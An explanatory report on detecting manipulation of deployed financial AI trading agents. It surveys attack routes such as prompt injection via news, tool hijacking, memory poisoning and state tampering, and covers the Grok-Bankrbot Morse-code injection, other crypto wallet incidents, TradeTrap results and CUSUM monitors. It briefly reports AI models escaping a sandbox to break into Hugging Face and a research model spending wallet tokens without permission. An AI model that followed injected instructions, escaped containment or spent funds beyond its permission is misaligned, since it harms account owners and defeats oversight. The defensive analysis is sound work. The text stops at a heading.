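# Detecting when the decisions of a deployed financial AI agent have been manipulated

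## What is a financial agent, and when are its decisions compromised?

A financial agent is a software system in which a language model, a program trained to read and write text, takes in information, decides what to do with money or securities, and acts on that decision. The model can reach the account only through tools, which are outside programs that fetch a price, read out a portfolio or send an order to a broker. By September 2026, customers of large brokerages and crypto exchanges were using such agents with real money, which gives outsiders a reason to interfere. Someone can feed an agent false news, take over a tool it calls, falsify the records it keeps or rewrite its instructions. In most of these cases the agent then places the order itself, with valid credentials, and anyone investigating has to work from the record of the decision.

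*SoK*, a survey of security in commerce conducted by agents (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), defines an autonomous financial agent by four conditions. The agent holds assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions independently, needs no human approval for each transaction, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges, payment networks and other agents. This definition excludes assistants that wait for a person to confirm every trade, chatbots that only give advice, and older trading bots that follow fixed rules.

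Mao and colleagues also grade agents by autonomy. At Level 0, the software recommends and people act. At Level 1, it executes pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits. People review a Level 2 agent only periodically, and they just set goals and constraints for a Level 3 agent. Manipulation is most dangerous at Levels 2 and 3, because nobody checks an order before it goes out.

### From a price to an order

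Before the agent starts, its operator sets the configuration: the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), the model, the list of tools, the permissions and the risk limits. A run then starts on a schedule or when the owner requests it. The program around the model combines the system prompt, the task and any notes from earlier runs into one text and passes it to the model. The model outputs more text, which can include a request to call a tool, such as one that looks up the latest price of a share. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the text and runs the model again.

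The text grows each round to include prices, news, the agent's positions and the model's written reasoning about them, until the model outputs a request to place an order. The order tool sends the order to the broker and returns a confirmation. The agent then saves a note for the next run describing what it did.

The model therefore gets all its information about the account second-hand. If the portfolio reader returns 8,000 dollars in cash, the model uses that figure even if the broker's records show a different one. The owner's instructions also reach the model in the same stream of text as a news article by a stranger. Nothing reliably separates the two, so the model can treat a sentence in the article as an instruction.

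Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for calling tools that others publish. Mao and colleagues describe MCP as the primary interface financial agents use to read market data and execute trades. An owner who connects an agent through MCP often relies on programs that someone else wrote and can change.

### Agents in use

Robinhood (2026), an American retail brokerage, announced on 27 May that customers could connect their own AI agents to its platform through MCP. The beta covered only shares. A customer opens a separate account for the agent, which can trade only with the money in that account. The app shows a feed of the agent's activity, notifies the customer of each trade and lets the customer disconnect the agent at any time. A companion product gives an agent a virtual credit card with a spending limit and optional manual approval of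 every purchase.

Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, against a customer base of 27.7 million, according to the technology news site The Information. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 customers had such accounts by late September, and attributes the figure to the company. That is still only about one customer in 190. Robinhood's launch announcement gives no count.

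That number may soon look small, because in the last week of September Robinhood began offering all of its roughly 29 million customers built-in agents that run on OpenAI or Anthropic models and need no technical set-up. A customer can tell an agent to check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold, or to run a strategy overnight. Customers can also cap how much the agent trades at a time and require it to ask before each transaction. By Mao and colleagues' definition, the product is an assistant if the customer requires that confirmation and an autonomous agent otherwise.

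Roberts also reports that agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 a day for each of the 150,000 accounts, so the figure probably includes requests for data as well as orders. Either way, few owners will review all of their agent's activity by hand.

It is less clear who holds the record of these decisions. If a trade looks wrong, Robinhood offers to compare what the customer asked the agent to do with what the agent did. Robinhood also states in its disclosures for connected agents that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents", and that data passed to an AI provider leaves its security environment. Robinhood can log every request that reaches its servers, but the AI provider or the customer may hold the record of the model's reasoning between those requests.

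Roberts notes that eToro, Public and Coinbase also let users connect agents through MCP. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a study of 15 academic designs for trading agents, Wang and Saxena (2026) name RockAlpha and Composer among the products that already manage real money.

Crypto wallet agents hold assets more directly. OpenClaw, an open-source framework, connects a model's reasoning to blockchain transactions. The model either controls the wallet's private keys, which are the secrets that authorise transfers, or has delegated authority to sign. Payment agents buy things such as data, computing time or goods. Under x402, a protocol that Coinbase initiated, a server that charges for a resource responds to an agent's request with payment instructions. The agent then pays and repeats the request, without human involvement.

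Stripe, Visa, Amazon and Google have released tools for agents that make payments, according to the technology news outlet SiliconANGLE (2026). The underlying standards vary in maturity. In early 2026, Mao and colleagues rated the Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe wrote with the payments blockchain Tempo, as the most mature of those they assessed, while the Agent Payments Protocol was still a research proposal with no widely adopted implementation.

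### The decision trace

A decision trace is the record of one decision, from the agent's configuration at the time to the outcome of the order. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) adopts a logging scheme with three kinds of record. Operational records list what the agent did and what resulted. Cognitive records hold its reasoning, plans and reflections. Contextual records hold data, such as a price, an article or a broker's reply, that passed between the agent and outside resources.

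The configuration does not clearly belong to any of these, since the operator sets it before the run begins. Zhang and colleagues give their auditing model the task specification along with the logged events. A trace meant to reveal tampering must also include the system prompt, the model version, the tool list and the limits, because an intruder may have changed them.

Here is an invented example of such a trace. An owner opens an account with 10,000 dollars. The agent buys 40 shares of one company at 50 dollars each, leaving 8,000 dollars in cash. Some weeks later, during a scheduled run, the agent reads five inputs and sells everything.

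| Entry | Content | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | System prompt: hold for the long term, sell if a company's solvency is in doubt. No order above 2,500 dollars. Model version, tool list | Stored with the trace |
| Input 1, portfolio reader | 40 shares, 8,000 dollars in cash | Contextual |
| Input 2, price feed | 50 dollars a share | Contextual |
| Input 3, company results | Sales and profit steady in the last quarter | Contextual |
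| Input 4, the agent's saved note | Bought to hold for several years | Contextual |
| Input 5, news feed | Headline: the company cannot repay its lenders | Contextual |
| Reasoning | Insolvency outweighs one steady quarter; sell the whole position | Cognitive |
| Order | Sell 40 shares | Operational |
| Outcome | Sold at 50 dollars; 10,000 dollars in cash, no shares | Operational |

The requests that fetched the five inputs are also operational records, but the table omits them for brevity. Given these entries, the sale is reasonable, because the owner asked for solvency to come first and the order is within its limit. Apart from fees, the account ends with the 10,000 dollars it started with, so the balance shows no loss. If the headline is false, the owner has given up a sound holding for no reason, and the only evidence is in the trace.

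### Three routes to the same sale

An agent's decisions are compromised when an outsider, or an insider without authority, has changed something that determines them. In the 40-share trace, the change could be in the inputs, in the tools and records, or in the configuration, and the final order could look identical in all three cases.

Poisoned inputs are the simplest case. The agent, its tools and its instructions all work as intended, but somebody has planted the headline it reads. If the headline contains only a false claim, the attack is an information injection, which uses ordinary-looking information that the agent treats as evidence. The method is older than language models. In 2000, a fake press release cost the American company Emulex 2.2 billion dollars of market value in 16 minutes. The three models that Wang and Saxena tested also sold their whole position after reading it.

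Prompt injection can also reach the agent through the news it reads. In this case, the article behind the headline contains an instruction that an outsider wrote for the model, and the agent sells because it follows that instruction. A monitor can look for instructions in text that should contain only news. Information injection includes no such instruction, so a monitor has to check where the claim came from and whether other sources confirm it. None of the 15 designs that Wang and Saxena examined is described as making both checks before the agent acts.

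Hijacked tools and records introduce falsehoods through something the agent depends on for its routine work. The price feed could return 20 dollars while the market trades at 50. A portfolio reader could report 800 dollars in cash when the broker holds 8,000, which would give the agent a reason to sell shares to raise money. False reports of an agent's own positions, cash or completed trades are called state tampering. An attacker could also change the saved note in input 4 to read "sell at the first bad news", which is called memory poisoning. A hijacked order tool could change the order without affecting the model's decision, so that the model submits an order to sell 4 shares and the broker receives one for 40.

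Someone can compromise an agent's decisions before a run begins by changing its configuration. They might raise the order limit, substitute another model, or rewrite the system prompt so that any unfavourable story justifies a sale. The headline that triggers a sale may then be true but trivial. Every input would pass a check against an independent source, so the owner could find the cause only by comparing the configuration in use with the one they approved.

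An attack can also use more than one route. A planted article might lead the agent to save a false note, and that note might influence a sale weeks later, when the article is no longer among the agent's inputs.

Wang and Saxena classify attacks differently, separating attacks on the information that markets rely on from direct attacks on the agent, which include prompt injection, tool exploitation and memory manipulation. A false headline and a headline with an embedded command fall into different classes, although both reach the agent through the news feed. This division suits someone designing defences, but someone reading a trace usually does not yet know the attacker's method, so it is easier to start from where the false or altered item appears. Wang and Saxena also include a class for compromised agents that go on to disturb the market, which concerns the consequences of a compromise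 more than its detection.

Mao and colleagues cover a wider range of threats, which they sort into five categories: agent integrity, transaction authorisation, trust between agents, market manipulation and regulatory compliance. Across these categories they describe 12 attack vectors, each running from one layer of the system to another. To find them, they listed layers such as reasoning, tools, asset custody, settlement and identity. For each ordered pair, they then asked whether compromising the first layer could cause harm in the second while bypassing the second layer's own defences.

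The 40-share sale fits that pattern. The credentials are valid and the account holds the shares, so the sale passes all of the broker's checks, which do not cover the layer where the fault lies.

Mao and colleagues mark several of the 12 vectors as more speculative because few papers demonstrate them directly. Two coders who classified a blinded sample of 30 cases agreed well on where attacks start and where they do harm (kappa of 0.85 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), but only 17 of the cases had complete labels from both. The scheme is useful for deciding where to look for attacks, but it doesn't estimate how often each one happens.

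### Bad decisions without an intruder

Many bad trades happen without the agent being compromised. For example, the model might confuse the company in a headline with another that has a similar name. Robinhood warns its customers that agents can misinterpret instructions or act on incomplete or outdated information.

An agent's behaviour can also change suddenly without manipulation, because the market has changed. If an accurate headline reports that a company is failing, an agent that has held the shares for weeks may sell them all at once. A monitor that looks only for unusual behaviour cannot distinguish this sale from a manipulated one.

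A model may also pursue aims that nobody gave it. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Zhang and colleagues cite the incident as a reason to monitor agents continuously. A financial agent that became dangerous through its own conduct in this way would need stopping just as urgently as a manipulated one, but investigators would find no outsider who had changed its inputs or configuration.

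Whether a decision is compromised or merely mistaken can depend on why an input is false. When an agent acts on a false headline, its decision is compromised if a manipulator planted the headline, but not if a journalist misread a court filing. The agent's trace could be identical in both cases. A monitor can establish that the headline is false by checking it against other sources, but establishing intent requires evidence from outside the trace.

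This affects how to score a monitor, the separate program that reads traces and raises alarms. Its true-positive rate is the share of compromised cases that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags. Zhang and colleagues use the same two measures but count harmful and harmless runs instead of compromised and clean ones. These categories differ slightly, because an agent that hasn't been manipulated can still make a harmful mistake, and a planted headline can trigger a compromised sale that happens to save the owner money.

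Neither the true-positive rate nor the false-positive rate means much alone. For example, a crude detector might flag every sale of an entire holding. Suppose it is tested on 100 compromised decisions, all of which are such sales, and 1,000 clean decisions, of which 150 are. It catches every compromised decision, for a true-positive rate of 100 percent, but it also flags 15 percent of the clean decisions, including sales by agents that had read the news correctly.

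## Has this happened to real financial agents, and what did the records show?

Outsiders have taken cryptocurrency from wallets tied to AI agents at least three times since March 2025. The public evidence consists mainly of blockchain transfers, operators' posts on the social network X, and press reports based on those posts. It shows where the money went but is much less clear about why. In two of the three cases, people still disagree about whether anyone deceived the agent.

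### AIXBT, March 2025

AIXBT, a bot that comments on crypto markets, also controlled what its operator called a simulation wallet, which it used to build model portfolios. The wallet held real ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and the bot could send it to other people.

On 18 March 2025, the AI crypto bot AIXBT sent about 55.5 ether, worth roughly 100,000 dollars, to an attacker. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that two "malicious replies" prompted the transfer. The bot's maintainer, who posts as 0rxbt, wrote that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation" and called it a "dashboard access hack". By this account, someone broke into the control panel the team uses to run the bot. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, the attacker allegedly got in at 2 a.m. UTC and queued two prompts telling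 the agent to transfer funds.

PointGuard AI, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reached the opposite conclusion. In *AI Trading Bot Manipulated Into Six-Figure Loss*, the company says that no credentials leaked and nobody broke into the infrastructure, and that attackers instead fed the agent repeated outside inputs until it accepted the transfer as normal. The company dates the theft to 19 March and offers no evidence of its own that the dashboard was intact.

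None of these accounts identifies who first noticed the transfer. The Block published its report about 16 hours after the alleged break-in. By then the team had paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved to new keys, but there was still no detailed technical breakdown. The Block guessed that the attacker had both manipulated the bot through social media posts and gained control over part of its operations.

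The maintainer was in a better position to know what happened, because the team could read the dashboard's logs, and its repairs were consistent with a break-in. But the maintainer also had an interest in that explanation. A team can fix a break-in by securing access, whereas a bot that strangers can persuade to pay them is a faulty product, and AIXBT's own crypto token had already fallen by more than 21 percent that day. PointGuard AI had an interest too, since its diagnosis suits the product it sells.

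The disagreement matters because the two diagnoses call for different detectors. If strangers' posts steered the agent, a monitor could scan public posts for text that reads as an instruction to pay. If an intruder queued the prompts in the dashboard, that scan would find nothing, because the commands would have come through the same channel as the team's own, possibly in the same style. The evidence would be in the login records, such as a session from an unfamiliar device, or in a prompt that nobody on the team had written.

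Acting on the wrong diagnosis would also leave the vulnerability in place. Filtering posts after a dashboard break-in wouldn't remove the intruder's access, and changing keys after a prompt injection wouldn't stop the bot from following strangers' instructions. A cap on payments to unknown addresses could have limited the loss in either case, but the team would still have needed to find the cause to know what to repair.

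### Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026

Bankr is a service that trades and transfers crypto in response to plain-language requests, which users can make by tagging its bot, Bankrbot, in a post on X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. One of those accounts belonged to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies publicly to other people's posts. Bankr's founder, who posts as 0xDeployer, said that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet, and that staff at Bankr and xAI did not control Grok's wallet. A public reply by Grok could therefore trigger a payment.

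Because Bankrbot waits for a request before each transaction, it does not quite meet Mao and colleagues' definition of an autonomous agent. In this case, though, the request came from another language model, so no person with authority over the wallet approved the payment.

On 4 May 2026, Bankrbot reported that it had sent 3 billion DRB crypto tokens from Grok's wallet to an outside address. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) traces the order to a post containing Morse code. Grok reportedly decoded the text and published the result as a plain request addressed to Bankrbot, which carried it out. This was a prompt injection that passed through two systems, and by the time the command reached Bankrbot, it looked like an ordinary customer request.

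Grok's wallet also held a membership token that reportedly widened what it could transfer. CryptoSlate reports only that the attacker had identified this token beforehand, while BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describes it as a gift. If a stranger did send it, the wallet's permissions changed before anyone issued an order, and a permission monitor could have raised an alarm then.

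Estimates of the loss differ, probably because the outlets valued the same tokens at different prices. BeInCrypto puts it at roughly $150,000, AMBCrypto at about $170,000, and CryptoSlate at $155,000 to $200,000. 0xDeployer said 80 percent of the funds had been returned and Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. AMBCrypto reports that 80 to 88 percent was returned under public pressure, but cautions that official statements had not fully verified the details.

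Anyone could notice this theft without special monitoring, because Bankrbot announced the transfer and it was visible on the blockchain. But the announcement came after the money had moved, and a blockchain transfer cannot be reversed.

0xDeployer said the failure inside Bankr happened because the developers left out a rule when they rewrote the agent. An earlier version had been hard-coded to ignore replies from Grok, which was meant to stop one model's output from injecting commands into another.

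The OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), a machine-written entry in its AI incident monitor, records that Bankrbot's developers cut Grok off in March 2025. By then Grok had issued 17 crypto tokens through the service, one of which reached a market value of 30 million dollars. The developers had therefore known about the route for 14 months, and comparing the new version's rules with the old ones could have revealed the gap before anyone used it. Bankr has since put a stronger block on Grok's account, and users can also stop Bankrbot from acting on X replies for their own accounts.

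CryptoSlate could not examine the original post, which had already been deleted, so the first step of the reconstruction relies on other people's accounts of it. Later coverage adds less confirmation than its volume suggests, because some of it, such as the article in the Russian-language outlet The Insider, retells CryptoSlate's story.

### Fourteen Bankr wallets, May 2026

Bankr had another theft about two weeks later. On 19 May it announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets on its platform, where the agent could swap, transfer and launch tokens at a user's request. At least some of the wallets belonged to customers, although The Merkle (2026) calls them internal wallets. One victim was Austen Allred, a technology entrepreneur.

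Yu Xian, a co-founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, attributed the theft to misplaced trust between agents, in which Bankrbot accepted Grok's output as a valid order, as it had in early May. Allred instead suspected that the attacker had obtained private keys. He had found no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account, according to Bitcoinist (2026).

The Merkle reports a loss of at least $170,000. Bitcoinist reports that three addresses Yu linked to the attacker held $440,000 in total, and that some users reported losing as much as $150,000 from a single wallet. The $440,000 may include money from elsewhere, and Bitcoinist describes the total as unconfirmed. Bankr stopped all transactions while it investigated and promised to repay everyone. Neither outlet makes clear whether Bankr's own checks or a customer's complaint uncovered the theft.

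The evidence for Yu's explanation is weak. In his Chinese-language post, which The Merkle reproduces, he cites a reply from Bankrbot itself as the source. If he had no other source, the explanation came from a language model describing an attack on its own platform, and the model may have repeated what people were writing about the theft from Grok's wallet.

The explanation also fits the facts poorly. Grok's replies could move money from Grok's wallet because that wallet belonged to Grok's X account. They probably could not have moved money from 14 other wallets without some further fault. Bankr had also just strengthened its block on Grok.

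Allred's evidence is thin too, since an attacker who deceived the agent through public posts wouldn't have needed to log in to his account either. Bankr's advice to victims supports his suspicion better. The company told them to abandon the affected wallets, create new ones with fresh recovery phrases on a clean device, and check their computers for malware. These steps make sense if keys have leaked, although a cautious company might recommend them anyway. QuillAudits' *The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026), a security firm's monthly roundup, lists the theft under compromised keys, but in a single line without evidence. Stolen keys seem the more likely explanation, but this is still a guess.

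If that guess is right, the attacker signed the transfers directly, without compromising the agent or involving its model, so a monitor reading decision traces would have had no decision to examine.

### Banks, brokers and borderline cases

No compromised AI agent at a regulated broker or bank appears to have been publicly documented as of December 2026. The closest report is a November warning from India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, about unauthorised payments at banks and other financial firms. *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers with AI tools altered business records or approval relationships, then let the normal payment process pay out without triggering an alert. CERT-In did not disclose how much money was lost, and nothing in the warning suggests that the attackers manipulated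 a bank's own AI agent.

The method would work just as well against an agent that approved payments based on those records. CERT-In pointed to weak spots in independent verification and reconciliation, the comparison of one set of records with another. It also said that AI tools had cut the time between break-in and final impact from days to a few hours in a campaign against Indian firms. At that speed, a daily reconciliation could come too late.

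Seven Democratic members of the US House Financial Services Committee wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission on 23 June with 13 questions about trading by AI agents. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) describes the letter as a request for information, not an accusation of wrongdoing.

The lack of documented cases at brokers is weak evidence that none have happened. Robinhood's agent accounts only opened in May 2026 and, more importantly, a manipulated stock trade is much harder to notice than a theft of crypto. In the three incidents above, a public ledger showed money leaving the wallet for a stranger's address. Someone who manipulated a brokerage agent would more likely profit through the market, for example by buying the shares beforehand, and the owner would see only a trade that went badly. Brokers may also have little reason to investigate. Finder's *What happens to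 your money* reviewed the disclosures of five platforms and found that all of them place the risk of investment decisions on the customer.

Several other widely reported losses involved no compromise of an agent. In February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip but mistakenly sent its entire holdings, about 250,000 dollars by its own account. That is more than the highest estimate for the Grok theft. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June an internal OpenAI research model spent tokens from a test wallet without permission while working on a crypto trading app. The tokens had little real value, and no outsider was involved.

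Exame's *ChatGPT recomenda site falso de criptomoedas* (2026) reports a much larger loss, about 2.1 million dollars. A user asked ChatGPT where to exchange a token and received a link to a fake site. The chatbot's wrong answer helped a criminal, but the user connected the wallet and signed the approval himself.

Spark's *AI Wallets Under Attack*, an article on a crypto vendor's site, attributes more than $40 million of losses in January 2026 to memory poisoning of trading agents on the Solana blockchain. This claim needs confirmation from an operator or an independent investigator before it can count as a documented case.

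### What a full trace would have settled

To choose between the maintainer's account of the AIXBT incident and PointGuard AI's, investigators would need to know where the two prompts came from. A log that recorded whether each prompt arrived as a public post or through a dashboard session, and under whose login, would be enough, provided that the intruder could not edit the log from the same dashboard.

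Bankrbot's trace of the Grok theft would look harmless on its own, because the account that owned the wallet asked for a transfer and the wallet had permission to make it. The stranger appears only in the post that Grok was answering. An investigator would therefore need Grok's inputs from xAI, Bankrbot's inputs from Bankr, and a way to match the two. With a saved copy of the post, the investigator could still read it after its deletion. If the trace included the configuration, the investigator could also see that the rule against Grok's replies was missing on 4 May, and could use earlier traces to find out when it disappeared.

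For the 14 wallets, an investigator could compare the transfers on the blockchain with the orders in Bankr's traces. If someone deceived the agent, each theft should have a matching request and order in the traces. If someone stole the keys, the blockchain would show transfers with no matching order. Such transfers would support Allred's suspicion, but only if Bankr could show that its traces were complete.

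## Does a compromised agent trade differently?

Unlike the robbed crypto wallets, a manipulated brokerage agent may keep buying and selling shares. A monitor that sees only its orders and positions must rely on signs such as how often it trades, how much of the account it invests and how much it puts into a single stock. Some attacks change these figures drastically and others hardly at all, and an attack that is obvious in one agent can be invisible in another.

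### Five attacks on two designs

The most detailed evidence comes from *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025), which Shanghai AI Laboratory published in December. *TradeTrap* tested two kinds of trading agent on recorded prices from October 2025 for about 100 stocks in the NASDAQ-100 index. In the adaptive agent, the model decides at each step which tool to call and when to trade. The procedural agent always goes through the same stages of analysis, decision and execution. Each agent started with 5,000 dollars and no shares. The researchers attacked one component at a time and kept everything else the same as in a run without an attack, so that they could attribute any difference to the attack.

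In the false-news attack, Yan and colleagues replaced news and social media posts about certain companies with invented crises and breakthroughs, but left the prices unchanged. In the hijacked-tool attack, a fake MCP server gave the adaptive agent false prices as well as false news. Yan and colleagues also reversed the cues in the agents' prompts about which signals favour buying and which favour selling. They call this prompt injection, but it is a configuration change because they edited the agents' own instructions.

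The other two attacks gave the agents false information about their own accounts. In the memory-poisoning test, the researchers added invented trades to the files where the agents store their positions. In the state-tampering test, they changed the holdings shown to an agent whenever it looked them up, while a separate record of its positions stayed correct.

The table below shows each indicator in the clean run and under attack. Exposure is the total size of the agent's positions as a share of the account's value, averaged over the month. Concentration is the share of the account in the largest holding.

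| Attack | Agent | Return (%) | Average exposure (%) | Average concentration (%) | Peak concentration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news | Adaptive | 11.59 → 5.26 | 84 → 69 | 43 → 41 | 80 → 77 |
| False news | Procedural | No clean figure → 5.83 | No clean figure → 27 | No clean figure → 13 | No clean figure → 19 |
| Hijacked data tool | Adaptive | Three-day case only | – | – | – |
| Altered prompt | Adaptive | 7.81 → 0.89 | 75 → 43 | 26 → 30 | 39 → 100 |
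| Altered prompt | Procedural | 0.91 → 0.57 | 21 → 21 | 13 → 12 | 19 → 16 |
| False position records | Adaptive | 7.81 → 1.88 | 75 → 59 | 26 → 21 | 39 → 43 |
| False position records | Procedural | 0.99 → −0.17 | 24 → 31 | 12 → 12 | 16 → 15 |
| State tampering | Adaptive | 7.81 → 9.83 | 75 → 88 | 26 → 44 | 39 → 63 |
| State tampering | Procedural | 0.91 → −61.02 | 21 → 647 | 13 → 98 | 19 → 100 |

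The altered prompt led the adaptive agent to make 391 trades instead of 47 and, at one point, to hold almost the whole account in one stock. Its average concentration rose only from 26 to 30 percent, so a monitor based on monthly averages would have missed the peak.

The same reversal left the procedural agent's trading pattern almost unchanged. Yan and colleagues report that it traded about as often as in the clean run, though they do not give the number of trades. The agent's fixed stages probably limit how often and how heavily it can trade, whatever its prompts contain, so the reversed instructions could make its choices worse without making its trades more frequent or larger.

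State tampering drove the two agents to opposite extremes. The adaptive agent was always shown a zero holding in one stock, so it kept buying more, while the procedural agent was always shown a holding it could sell, so it kept selling. The test allowed short selling, which means selling borrowed shares that must later be returned. The procedural agent therefore owed more and more shares as the price rose, and its account fell from $5,000 to about $1,930. Its positions averaged more than six times the value of its account, so a simple cap on exposure would have caught this long before the end of the month.

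False position records had a subtler effect. The adaptive agent invested less than before, and neither agent's concentration changed much. A monitor that looks only for frantic trading would probably miss this attack.

Reading news led the adaptive agent to make larger bets, whether or not the news was true. Its peak concentration was 39 percent in the clean run without a news feed, 80 percent with genuine news, and 77 percent with false news. An alarm on concentration would have gone off in both news runs, and checking the text might not have helped tell them apart, since false news can read exactly like true news.

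Yan and colleagues describe the hijacked data tool only through a three-day example. On 22 October, the fake server quoted Microsoft at 200 dollars and Apple at 100, about 60 percent below their real prices, and the agent spent 1,900 dollars on the two stocks. The next day the quotes recovered and the agent sold everything. Its two purchases and two sales over two days matched the clean agent's average of about two trades a day, so the number of trades would not have looked unusual. Comparing the quotes with an independent price source would have exposed them as false immediately.

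On the third day, the agent's notes listed nine Apple shares that it had already sold. Yan and colleagues blame the rapid swings in the data for this error, but they compare the run only with true market values, not with a clean run, so the agent might have lost track of its holdings without any attack.

### Why profit is a poor indicator

Under state tampering, the adaptive agent's return rose from 7.81 to 9.83 percent, so an owner who watched only the balance would have seen no sign of a problem. The attack had pushed more of the account into one stock, and that stock happened to go up.

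Adjusting returns for risk does not solve the problem. The Sharpe ratio, a common measure of risk-adjusted return, divides the average return by how much returns vary, so higher is better. The procedural agent that lost 61 percent of its money had a Sharpe ratio of 1.98, slightly above the 1.92 that the same design scored in one of its clean runs. This can happen because the average daily return can be positive while the account shrinks. For example, a 50 percent loss followed by a 60 percent gain is an average gain of 5 percent a day, but leaves only 80 percent of the money.

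Losses are also too common among clean agents to be evidence of an attack. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe two fleets of agents that their company, DX Research Group, ran between February and August 2026. In the first, 3,505 customers funded agents that traded real ether for 21 days, and about 16 percent of the accounts finished with a profit. The second fleet trades mostly with simulated money at live prices. In one week of August, 15 percent of its agents were in profit, compared with 53 percent of human traders on the same exchange.

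Results also vary by chance. In the second fleet, identical instruction templates produced results about 3,500 dollars apart. Shifting the start time of the same agent set-up by 15 minutes turned a loss of 88 dollars into a gain of 21. The heaviest losses came mainly from settings that owners had chosen themselves. Agents that chased price trends at the highest trading frequency held only about 11 percent of the positions but had 128 of the 205 forced liquidations.

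The smaller differences in TradeTrap may also be due to chance. Yan and colleagues tested a single month and report no repeated runs. *EvolveTrade* (2026), a study of agents that revise their own trading rules, repeats each experiment three times. Its simplest agent returned 4.15 percent in September 2025, with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points between runs. The procedural agent's fall from 0.91 to 0.57 percent under the altered prompt in TradeTrap is smaller than that standard deviation. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different agents, but the fall could easily be noise.

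TradeTrap's clean runs also differ from one another. The procedural agent's clean return is 0.91 percent in two of the comparisons and 0.99 percent in a third. Its peak concentration is 19 percent in one clean run and 16 percent in another, a gap as large as the one between its clean and altered-prompt runs. TradeTrap describes the agent's 5.83 percent return under false news as close to its clean baseline, but every clean return it reports for that agent is below 1 percent.

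The test also left out trading fees and slippage, the difference between the price an agent expects and the price it gets. With those costs, the adaptive agent's 391 trades would have hurt its return more.

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026), a later study of attacks on trading systems, objects that TradeTrap's attacks assume internal access to tool servers and to the interfaces through which an agent reads its account. This is a good reason not to use the results to estimate how likely such attacks are. The objection matters less for detection, which depends on how an agent behaves after it has been compromised. The largest effects, such as the eightfold rise in trades and the exposure of 647 percent, are also far too big for differences between runs to explain.

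### Detecting a lasting change

Yan and colleagues measured damage and did not test a monitor, but their trade counts are enough to show how one could work. A single busy day is weak evidence, because clean agents have busy days too. A better test adds up small excesses over many days and raises an alarm when the total becomes too large. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, does this. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a manual page for statistical software, gives a version that detects increases. Written in trades per day, it is:

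Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − K)

xₜ is the number of trades on day t, and μ is the agent's normal daily number. K, the allowance, is the excess that the test ignores each day. The sum S starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so a long quiet period does not offset later busy days. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, h.

In the 23 trading sessions of October 2025, the adaptive agent made 47 trades when clean, about 2 a day, and 391 under the altered prompt, about 17 a day. Yan and colleagues do not publish daily counts, so this example assumes the agent spread its trades evenly. Suppose the owner sets μ at 2, K at 2 and h at 8.

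On a normal day with 2 trades, the calculation gives 0 + 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, so S stays at zero. On the first day under the altered prompt, it gives 0 + 17 − 2 − 2 = 13, which is above 8, so the alarm goes off.

A plain limit of ten trades a day would have worked just as well in this case. The cumulative sum is more useful for detecting a smaller rise that lasts. If the agent moved from 2 trades a day to 5, every day would add 1 to the sum, and the alarm would go off on the ninth day. A single day with 5 trades would raise the sum to 1, and the next normal day would return it to zero.

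A smaller K or h triggers the alarm sooner but also causes more false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the monitoring of language models as the same balance between false alarms and delay, and notes that a model's behavior at one moment may depend on what came before. Such dependence is common in trading. An agent building up a position may buy for several days in a row, and the sum will grow faster than it would if each day were independent.

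If an agent that starts with only cash bought 13 different shares in its first session, the sum would reach 9 and the owner would get a false alarm. The monitor should therefore start counting after the agent has bought its first portfolio.

None of the three indicators reveals the procedural agent's reversed prompt. Its trading frequency hardly changed, so xₜ stays near μ, the allowance more than covers the difference, and S remains at zero for the whole month. Average exposure rose only slightly, from 20.78 percent under the clean prompt to 21.18 percent under the reversed one. With an allowance of 2 percentage points, a typical day gives 0.4 − 2, which is negative, so the sum again stays at zero. Average concentration fell by about half a point, which is too little to trigger even a second test that looks for decreases.

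*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) makes the general point that monitors built on metrics chosen in advance can miss changes those metrics do not cover. The procedural agent changed which shares it preferred and why. An owner could add an indicator for that, such as how often the agent buys after bad news, but would have to think of it beforehand, and each extra indicator adds false alarms.

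Thresholds also transfer badly from one agent to another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) took CUSUM rules developed on GPT-4o mini to detect drift in long conversations and applied them to two other models. The rules caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations in one model and 1 of 18 in the other. A simpler threshold on a different measure caught 11 and 16, but it also flagged 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. These tests used conversations rather than trades, but an owner who copies thresholds from someone else's agent, or keeps the old ones after a model upgrade, takes the same risk.

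### When a clean agent sets off the alarm

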